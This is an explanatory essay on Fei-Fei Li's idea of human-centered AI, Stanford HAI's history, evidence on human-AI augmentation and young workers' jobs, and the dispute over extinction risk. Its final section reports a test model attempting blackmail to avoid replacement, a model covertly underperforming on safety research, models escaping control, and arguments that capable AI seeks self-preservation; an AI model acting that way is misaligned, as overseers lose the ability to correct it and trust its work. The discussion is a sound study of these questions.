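# Human-centered AI: Fei-Fei Li's idea, Stanford's institute, and the dispute over extinction risk

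## What human-centered AI means and how Stanford built an institute on it

Human-centered AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that starts from people's needs and judges the technology by how it affects them. In 2018, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave this name to an approach with three goals: AI should draw more on human intelligence, it should enhance people instead of replacing them, and concern for its effects on people should guide its development. Stanford opened an institute based on those goals, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), in March 2019.

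Many others also use the term "human-centered AI". The Syracuse University iSchool, a school of information studies, says that IBM, the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab and the framework of the EU's AI Act share much the same principles as Stanford, but acknowledges that no universal checklist exists. (Human-computer interaction is the study and design of how people use computers. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at Maryland, has his own framework for human-centered AI.) Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* gives a looser definition for general use: "an approach to AI that prioritizes human needs, values, and well-being". Few developers would object to that. Li's three goals are more specific, and the definition doesn't include the first, which is to give machines more humanlike understanding.

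### The essay of March 2018

Li was on leave from Stanford when she wrote about the idea. From January 2017 to September 2018 she worked at Google as a vice president and as chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. She was already well known for ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that helped set off the current era of deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks are trained on large amounts of data.

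Li had used the phrase before the essay. In *Put Humans at the Center of AI*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2017) asked her what she had learned so far at Google, and she answered that "we need to be much more human-centered". Her explanation was mostly technical. She said AI was good at recognising patterns but poor at context, and recalled an old line about a machine that makes a perfect chess move while the room is on fire. For her, making AI more human-centered meant, above all, giving it contextual understanding and the ability to reason.

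Five months later, Li (2018) added the social half in *How to Make A.I. That's Good for People*. The New York Times published the essay on March 7, 2018, and Google, her employer, published the same text on its blog as *How to make AI that's good for people*.

The first goal is technical, for AI to reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. Li's example came from her own lab, where a program that writes captions for photographs had described one as "a man riding a horse". The caption was correct but missed that both the man and the horse were bronze. The program also correctly captioned a picture of zebras grazing under a rainbow, but conveyed nothing of what makes such a picture worth looking at. Li concedes that this complaint may seem inconsequential, but argues that a machine with no grasp of such things is unlikely to anticipate what people need, let alone add to their well-being.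 She proposed reconnecting AI with psychology, cognitive science and even sociology, and pointed out that ImageNet grew from WordNet, a cognitive scientist's project to organise the concepts of English.

This part of the essay is the most dated. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the institute's yearly survey of the field, several leading models now match or beat human baselines on reasoning that combines text with images, but the top model reads an analog clock correctly only 50.1% of the time. So by the spring of 2026, the narrow abilities that bothered Li in 2018 had become broader but uneven. The progress seems to have come more from larger models and more computing power than from the disciplines she hoped to bring in.

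Her second goal, "enhancing us, not replacing us", is the one people most often attach to the label. She suggests that in surgery, software and specialised hardware could keep track of mundane tasks and guard against error, fatigue and distraction, while the surgeon concentrates on what takes dexterity and adaptability. In elderly care, sensors could monitor drug doses and run through safety checklists, leaving carers more attention for the people they look after. Using AI to make a person better at a task they still do or direct is called augmentation.

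Both examples also involve automation, which means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person used to do, such as checking doses. Li openly describes a trend toward automating the repetitive, error-prone and dangerous parts of jobs, which leaves people the creative, intellectual and emotional roles "for which humans are still best suited". So she wants to protect the person's job as a whole, while letting machines take over individual tasks. The word "still" matters because the boundary between enhancing and replacing people moves if machines become better at creative and intellectual work. Li offers no rule for where that boundary should lie.

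The third goal addresses a limit of the second: Li writes that no amount of ingenuity will fully remove the threat of job losses, so concern for the effect on people has to guide the technology "at each step". She also warns of bias against underrepresented groups, the conflict between AI's need for data and people's privacy, and the geopolitical consequences of a global race. Her requests are mild and do not include regulation. She wants universities to connect computer science with the social sciences and humanities, governments to encourage a wider range of children to study computer science, and companies to adopt ethical policies.

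Li doesn't mention extinction either. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all people. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It is one way extinction might happen, though people could also survive it. "Doomer" is an informal and usually dismissive word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. Present harms are damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as job loss, bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. Everything on Li's 2018 list is a present harm, apart from geopolitical rivalry, which fits the category awkwardly.

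The contrast with doomers came a little later. In New America's 2019 *Resilience Audio Interview*, Li described two crises that coincided in about 2014. Prominent people were talking in the media about Terminators and the doom of humanity. Her own daily crisis was the field's lack of diversity. She was the only woman on the faculty of Stanford's AI lab, and women made up at most a tenth of the technical people at conferences. She linked the two in that interview, arguing that anyone who worries about Terminators should care about who builds the machines, because the builders' values go into them.

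### From a driveway to an institute

The institute began with a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016, as she and John Etchemendy recount in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician, was then Stanford's provost and was buying the house next to Li's back yard. Li reminded him that he had worked to bring technology into the humanities, and said that the humanities now had to be brought into technology too. Nearly everyone building AI had trained in mathematics, computer science or engineering, and she wanted philosophers, historians and behavioural scientists to take part. During 2017 she took the idea to Stanford's new president and brought in two colleagues from computer science, James Landay and Chris Manning. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, she asked him to lead the project with her.

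They announced it in October 2018. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), Li and Etchemendy explained why they thought a university was the right place for it. Like nuclear energy and biotechnology, they wrote, AI can be used for good or harm, but unlike them it is decentralised and global, with a fairly low barrier to entry. "We can't control something so diffuse", they concluded, though people can still guide it. (They meant control over the spread of a technology, not over a particular system.) That premise suits an institute that studies, teaches and advises, but it looks weaker now, at least for the most advanced systems. According to Stanford HAI's own survey, industry produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, and the most advanced systems increasingly come from a small number of organisations. But the survey also found that models anyone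 can download are more competitive than ever, and those are as hard to control as Li and Etchemendy feared.

The institute formally launched on March 18, 2019, before an audience of more than 900, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). About 200 faculty members from all seven of Stanford's schools had signed up, and the institute had already funded about 50 research teams. Li and Etchemendy became co-directors.

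For the launch they recast the three goals as the letters of the institute's name. H stands for human impact, which researchers must study and forecast to guide development. A stands for augment, meaning that applications should add to human capabilities and not replace humans. I stands for intelligence as subtle as our own. This goal came first in the 2018 essay but now comes last, and Li told New America that its purpose is to make the other two achievable. Human impact also grew from a concern that developers should have, as the essay described it, into a research programme by 2019, and Li wanted as much effort and money to go into understanding AI's effects as into improving the technology.

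In *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Adams lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the institute's first distinguished fellows. They are three of the scientists who later became best known for warning about extinction risk, so the later dispute over that risk should not be read back into the founding.

### What the institute does, and where it stands in late 2026

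Much of the institute's public influence comes from its AI Index survey. The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI and first appeared in 2017, before the institute existed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the aim is to give policymakers, journalists, executives and the public "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data". The ninth edition, from April 2026, has nine chapters on subjects including technical performance, medicine and public opinion. The Index is probably the clearest example of the institute pursuing its goal about human impact. The 2026 edition reported 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024, though the rise could reflect better reporting as well as more harm. It also found that 73% of experts expect AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

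Since 2022 the institute has brought congressional staff, rather than the lawmakers themselves, to Stanford each summer for a three-day boot camp. Stanford HAI invites mid-level and senior staff from the House and the Senate to its *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* and pays for their flights and lodging. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* counted 24 attendees in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, based on travel disclosures.

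Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the programme for that August's event, which is a fair guide to what the institute thinks Congress needs to know. Landay opened with a talk called "A Call for Human-Centered AI", and later sessions covered data, chips, health care, schools, energy, national security and the law. A dinner speech addressed automation and the future of work. One session dealt with making AI safe and robust. No session had extinction or loss of control in its title, though speakers may have raised either.

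The institute also funds research, with $60 million in grants so far. Some of that work is very close to the ideas in the essay. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *About* page linked to news of a video system that monitors intensive-care patients around the clock and helps doctors notice early signs of delirium, much like the help Li had in mind for carers of old people.

In May 2026 Stanford merged the institute with Stanford Data Science, which had its own research centres and a large computing cluster. The combined body keeps the Stanford HAI name and has a network of more than 400 scholars, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026). Landay, a human-computer interaction researcher, is its director. Li keeps the title of founding director, co-chairs the advisory council with former Stanford president John Hennessy, and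 advises the current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across the university. She also runs an AI company, World Labs.

In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay said the merger was needed because AI had moved faster than the founders expected, and the time left to shape it for the public good had become "much, much shorter". He wants teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers and designers, where a traditional lab might have five. He also asks researchers to design for the user, the community and society together, from the start of a project through its maintenance, because a product can suit its user and still hurt people who never use it. Li described the approach in similar terms in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a 2024 interview with the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, as rings of responsibility that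 widen from the individual to society. The institute has kept its three goals. But seven years after it opened with "human-centered AI" in its name, Stanford University describes Landay as "now working to define" what the term means in practice.

The institute has begun to define itself against other views of AI. On its Stanford HAI page, it offers "a rigorous, empirically grounded alternative to the extremes dominating public conversation", but does not name the extremes. Stanford University (2025) reported that Li had named two at a Stanford policy forum in November 2025: "total extinction, doomsday, machine overlord" and a "total utopia" of infinite productivity. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Glossary* has entries for AI safety, alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour match what people want) and recursive self-improvement (an AI system improving its own capabilities),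 but none for extinction risk or loss of control.

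## How AI is supposed to augment people, and whether it does

The goal of enhancing people instead of replacing them is much older than Li's essay. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (then part of Stanford University), published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a programme for using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems. He treated people, machines, language and working methods as one system, and wanted to improve them together. His group later invented the computer mouse.

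Engineers in Britain, such as Mike Cooley and Howard Rosenbrock, were already calling for "human-centred systems" in the 1980s. Cooley, a trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, had seen computer-controlled machinery take the skill out of skilled jobs. He and Rosenbrock wanted machines that left the worker in charge, such as a lathe that its operator could program, so they were arguing about power in the workplace as much as about design.

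Li's essay states the aim but gives designers no method. Ben Shneiderman, a Maryland computer scientist, offers one. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of such frameworks, treats his as the fullest modern version of Engelbart's idea.

### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The car industry's six levels of self-driving work the same way. A designer who uses such a scale chooses a single level, and each step towards automation leaves the person with less control.

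Shneiderman asks two separate questions instead: how much does the machine do, and how much does the person control? That gives four kinds of system, here with one of his examples of each:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle | Phone camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap | Airbag |

The phone camera shows how automation and user control can both be high at once. The screen previews the picture, and the preview changes as the user moves or zooms. The camera sets the aperture and focus, and compensates for shaky hands and difficult light. The user can overrule much of this by turning off the flash, choosing a portrait or panorama mode, or cropping the picture afterwards. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person standing behind it, a tap on the person corrects the mistake. The camera does nearly all the technical work, but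 the user decides what the picture is of. Control is also easy and low-risk here, because anyone can judge a picture at a glance and a bad one does no harm.

Shneiderman's example of a harder case is a hospital pump that delivers pain medicine. A plain drip gives a fixed dose, so automation and control are both low. A more automated pump could choose doses from body sensors, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a hand trigger lets the patient decide, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to set safe doses for that patient, and explains the limits. Staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps and review their records.

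He doesn't want every device to work like the camera. An airbag has to open before a driver could react, so he accepts full computer control there, provided its makers test it heavily and monitor it in use. With a bicycle or a piano, people want the skill itself, so automating it would defeat the purpose. Too much human control can also kill people, so he favours safeguards such as a breath test that stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

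Shneiderman's leading example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. According to him, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and pilots weren't trained to override it. The case fits his framework well because a page in the manual and some training would have given pilots more control without removing any automation.

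Shneiderman also rejects the common metaphor of the computer as a teammate or partner. He thinks it distracts designers from what computers do unusually well, and he wants responsibility to stay clearly with people. His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, suggests other images, including "supertools" and control centres. He also thinks a good interface is not enough. He wants engineers to keep audit trails, like the flight recorders in aircraft, managers to encourage staff to report near misses, and regulators, auditors and insurers to check the work from outside.

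The framework has a serious gap because it lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, which Shneiderman lists as something researchers still have to develop. Without them, a company can put its own product in the same category as the phone camera, and critics have no agreed way to show that it belongs elsewhere. He also leaves open how people can keep skills they rarely use and how they can stay alert when they have little to do.

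### Do people and AI do better together?

Whether augmentation works depends on the standard used. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two. Augmentation means that a person with AI scores higher on average than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair also scores higher on average than the AI alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested both by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, following a plan registered in advance. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. At g = 0.5, the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group, if scores follow a bell curve.

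People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.23). Much depended on which was stronger, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54). Combinations tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer AI was closing the gap.

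The follow-up gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = -0.35). They did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is roughly what Li proposed for surgeons and carers. But that finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

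Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so most of the research can't show whether the person was needed. The results also vary widely between experiments. The I² figures, which measure how much results differ beyond chance, are above 90%. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single job, which is a reason to look at particular cases. The results don't establish what happens to people's skills over time. The AI agents may also have made errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate bodies of evidence support the same conclusion.

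The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which doctors with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. But the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone. People and machines made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out when researchers combined their answers. So people can improve diagnoses even when the AI system is strong, but just giving them the AI's advice may not be enough to get that benefit.

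METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower. In a later experiment (METR, 2026), returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thinks the gain could be much larger for developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment. Late-2025 tools probably sped up this work, but it is unclear by how much.

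### What has happened to young workers

Experiments measure performance on a task, but the fear about replacement concerns jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update of a study first released a year earlier, provides the most discussed evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist and a senior fellow at Stanford HAI. The team used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

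They found no widespread loss of jobs. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people, but they did not dismiss more of them.

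Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test the distinction between automation and augmentation. They use an index from the AI company Anthropic that classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the AI does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. Augmenting use had no significant link with their employment, but it went with slightly higher growth, about 2 points, among workers aged 41 to 49. In newer data, the simple comparison of occupations by augmenting use gives mixed results, but automating use is still linked to employment losses among young workers.

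This evidence supports the automation half of Li's distinction better than the augmentation half. Automating use is associated with losses for young workers, but augmenting use isn't clearly associated with gains. The index is also a rough guide, because it records how people use a chatbot, not how employers reorganise jobs.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dispute that AI is the main cause. They point out that job advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The US central bank had just begun to raise interest rates sharply, and many exposed jobs are in industries that are sensitive to borrowing costs. They also show that a general hiring freeze can reduce the number of young workers even if it doesn't target them. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers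 at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that interest rates don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The August data strengthen that reply, because the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates leaves it almost unchanged. The point about ageing is harder to dismiss, but the authors find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where ageing should matter less.

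Education is a bigger problem for the study. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18% to 9%. The adjustment may remove the effect of something else, such as damage to schooling during the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2%, not clearly different from zero, compared with 13% in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

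Other research also suggests that the problem is limited. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred a slight effect on overall unemployment. A Danish study that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite found that AI had essentially no effect on earnings or hours. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but nobody has established by how much.

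### Why would an employer choose augmentation?

Shneiderman's advice is for people who design technology. Employers decide how to use it, and they may have good reason to replace workers wherever they can. If AI alone does a task as well as a worker with AI, and costs less, a firm that keeps the worker has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The experiments suggest that such tasks exist, because in the 2024 analysis, adding a person made the result worse where AI alone outperformed people alone. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson made the related argument that technologists, business leaders and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate, and that workers who become replaceable lose bargaining power as well as income.

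One answer is that the technology doesn't determine whether an occupation is automated or augmented. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the economists David Autor and James Manyika for the view that this is ultimately a choice. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about who makes the choice and what they gain from it.

Making work cheaper can increase the demand for workers. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* compares labour with coal, which people burned more of once they could use it more efficiently. Suppose AI lets each worker produce 50% more, and the firm lowers its price. If customers then buy 50% more, the firm needs as many workers as before, and if they buy still more, it has to hire. If they buy only 20% more, it needs a fifth fewer workers. So augmentation can eliminate jobs even when it works as its designers hoped, and the number lost depends on demand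 for the product.

Supporters can also reply that if machines take over only the routine parts of a job, as Li expects, the remaining work may pay better. But Autor and Neil Thompson, whose research Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite, expect that higher wages in such an occupation could come with lower employment. The higher pay would then help the people who remain in the occupation, but not those who never get hired.

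The objection seems right about design alone. Taxes, training subsidies, labour agreements and liability rules can change which option is more profitable, and a serious programme of augmentation would need some of them. In Shneiderman's framework, regulators and insurers create such incentives for safety, but protecting jobs is not their task.

### Control over AI that works alone

The phone camera's user is present the whole time, but an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, may work for a day or more between human instructions. It is much less obvious that an agent can combine high automation with high human control.

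Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The company is moving towards more autonomous agents. In October 2026 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true if AI speeds up parts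 of the work while people still direct most of it.

The 88% figure gives Shneiderman some support, since it shows people taking part in work that AI has largely automated. But it measures how often they were needed, not whether they understood a change well enough to stop a bad one. It also implies that about one change in eight needed no such help.

His design principles call for a continuous view of what the machine is doing, small reversible steps, and feedback on every action. A camera can provide all of that in a fraction of a second. But if an agent makes 2,000 edits in a day and its supervisor has an hour to review them, each edit gets less than two seconds. The supervisor then faces the old trade-off again, and must either spend longer, which uses up some of the time the agent saved, or skim and give up some control.

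Good design can still soften it. A company can limit what an agent can access, require approval before anything irreversible, keep a full record, and use software to flag the steps that most need a person's judgment. This resembles the control centre for pain pumps. But an agent with broad access, unlike a pump that does one thing within known limits, can go wrong in ways nobody thought to watch for. So the two axes are separate in principle, but probably linked in practice for long unsupervised work.

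Experts disagree about how strong that link will be. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop on automating AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that some expect this automation to weaken human understanding and control, while others see it as an extension of existing tools. The kind of measure of control that Shneiderman asked for would help. For example, researchers could plant errors in a day of an agent's work and count how many the supervisor catches before they do damage.

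## Fei-Fei Li's case against the focus on extinction, and the replies

Some scientists fear that people could lose control of far more than one agent's work. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), they included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, so the list included all three future critics whom Stanford HAI had once named distinguished fellows.

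Li disagrees with the focus on extinction. She holds that AI is a tool whose values come from people, that present harms deserve priority, that predictions of doom and utopia are both exaggerated, and that talk of extinction distracts policymakers. These claims need separate answers because someone could accept one and reject the rest.

She does think the question is fair. When MIT Technology Review asked her about Hinton's fears in November 2023, she said "I absolutely respect that" and agreed that people should discuss them (*AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*).

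### Is AI only a tool?

Li put this claim most plainly in her spring 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology: "tools don't have independent values—their values are human values". She said her fears about the future are of people's irresponsibility and the unfair role of power and money. That September, at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI*, she objected that hyperbole about existential harm ignores that AI is a physical system, housed in data centres and tied to human society. In February 2025 she said that chatbots "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness", according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*.

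Russell had already answered the point about consciousness in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a 2014 comment for the website Edge, where he wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Problems arise when a system is very good at pursuing a goal that leaves something out. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and its goal counts only the harvest. If more water always means a bigger harvest, the best plan for that goal gives all 100 units to the farm. The system would harm the river's fish without any hostility toward them, because its goal doesn't include them.

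The same reasoning applies to switching a system off. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone turns it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death.

Hinton made a similar argument at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, in August 2025. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes him as saying that smart AI systems "will very quickly develop two subgoals", staying alive and getting more control. Both are useful for almost any other goal. Bengio warned in May 2026 of machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

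So even if Li is right that all of an AI system's values come from people, the system can still be dangerous, because people may choose its goal badly or instil one by accident in training. Her claim is strongest as a point about responsibility. The people who built and deployed the system would be to blame for a disaster, but we can't infer from this how likely a disaster is.

A defender of Li could reply that Russell's robot pursues one goal relentlessly, and that today's language models may not work like that. They learn mostly from human writing, then from further training on people's preferences and on tasks. Some of the alarming evidence also comes from artificial tests. Egan mentions a model that tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced, but the engineer and the affair were invented for the test. By August 2026, though, Hinton could point to real events.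 *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic had published incident reports about models that occasionally escaped their control.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. That behavior fits badly with the idea of AI as a tool that carries out its user's wishes, but it doesn't show that the model sought power or its own survival.

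Li and Hinton also disagree about what to aim for. Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, told the 2025 conference that keeping AI submissive won't work once it is much smarter than people. He proposed giving it "maternal instincts", because the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. Li, a longtime friend of his, told CNN the next day, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful.

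Li's objection to Hinton's remedy is reasonable, since people who depend on a machine's affection have already lost much of the agency she wants to protect. But it isn't evidence against his prediction that people will lose control unless something changes. He could be right about that even if she is right that people must keep control.

### Which harms should come first

Li told the Observer, a British newspaper, in November 2023 that she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now". Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* introduced the interview as an explanation of why existential worries are not her priority. She named misinformation, disruption of work, bias and loss of privacy to MIT Technology Review, a list close to the one she gave in 2018. She also worried that power was gathering in a few companies because a large model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than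 any university could afford.

She went further at a Bloomberg conference in May 2024. According to Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*, she said the risk of human extinction had been "blown out of control" and "belongs to the world of sci-fi", though she again saw nothing wrong with thinking about it. Calling extinction science fiction is a claim about how likely it is, so it needs a separate argument from the claim that other harms are more urgent, which is about priorities.

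The usual reply to the claim about priorities starts from the size of the loss. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as the Second World War caused. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% means 800 million to 1.6 billion. Extinction also can't be reversed, so people who want to prevent it have to act before they have proof.

The weak point of this calculation is the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. If the imagined loss is big enough, even a tiny guess at the probability can outweigh every known harm. By contrast, researchers can observe the harms Li prioritizes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and check whether a remedy works. That is a good reason to spend heavily on present harms but a weaker one to neglect extinction, particularly as the signers of the 2023 statement asked only that it be a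 priority alongside other large risks.

The two kinds of risk have also become harder to separate. At the August 2026 Ai4 conference, where he shared a stage with Li, Hinton described University of Toronto research on a new kind of computer worm built cheaply with language models. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw in every machine, but this one looks for a new flaw each time. It is a present danger that involves software acting beyond its makers' control, though it wouldn't kill everyone. Li acknowledged the risk to cybersecurity.

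### Doom and utopia as two exaggerations

Li often criticises optimists and pessimists together. At Bloomberg's technology conference in June 2026, she said the public debate was "all sucked into the polarized extreme of doomism or total utopian", according to CEOInterviews' *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse*. She argued that this leaves a void "where real people live" and look for answers. At Ai4 two months later, she again objected to both extremes and asked for "science, not science fiction", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*.

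Part of her worry is the effect of fear, which she told the audience at Ai4 doesn't help anyone learn or help policymakers make rational policy. In a Bloomberg interview that August, she warned that a backlash could hold the technology back and took some of the blame: "we've done a bad job communicating with the public", according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently explained the public's fear of AI differently. He denied that warnings were the main cause and thought the industry deserved more criticism for not yet delivering the great benefits it had promised, according to 小小 (2026), in *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, a Chinese account of Li's interview.

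Li's point is fair as a criticism of the tone of the debate, but a moderate position isn't more likely to be true just because it lies between two others. Her picture of opposite camps also misdescribes some of the people she disagrees with. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% thinks that humanity will probably survive, and Hinton expects radical new drugs and much better cancer treatment. He is both fearful and hopeful about the technology because he thinks it will be extremely powerful. People hold both views more often than Li suggests.

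### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, Li published three principles for AI policy. The best known is that policy should be based on "science, not science fiction", so that policymakers avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios", whether utopian or apocalyptic. She raised the subject again in an August 2026 interview with Bloomberg. According to 小小, she thinks that Silicon Valley's talk of extinction and of machines ruling over people distracts from the real work of policy, and that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is good for humanity is dangerous.

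Others suspect that the distraction is deliberate. At Ai4, Andrew Ng, who used to lead the AI research team Google Brain, accused leading companies of spreading fear to get laws against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, calls the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. But a company can exploit a real risk, so we can learn little about the danger from its motive. Li has commercial interests too. She runs World Labs and is the new chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD, as Gioino (2026) noted in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*.

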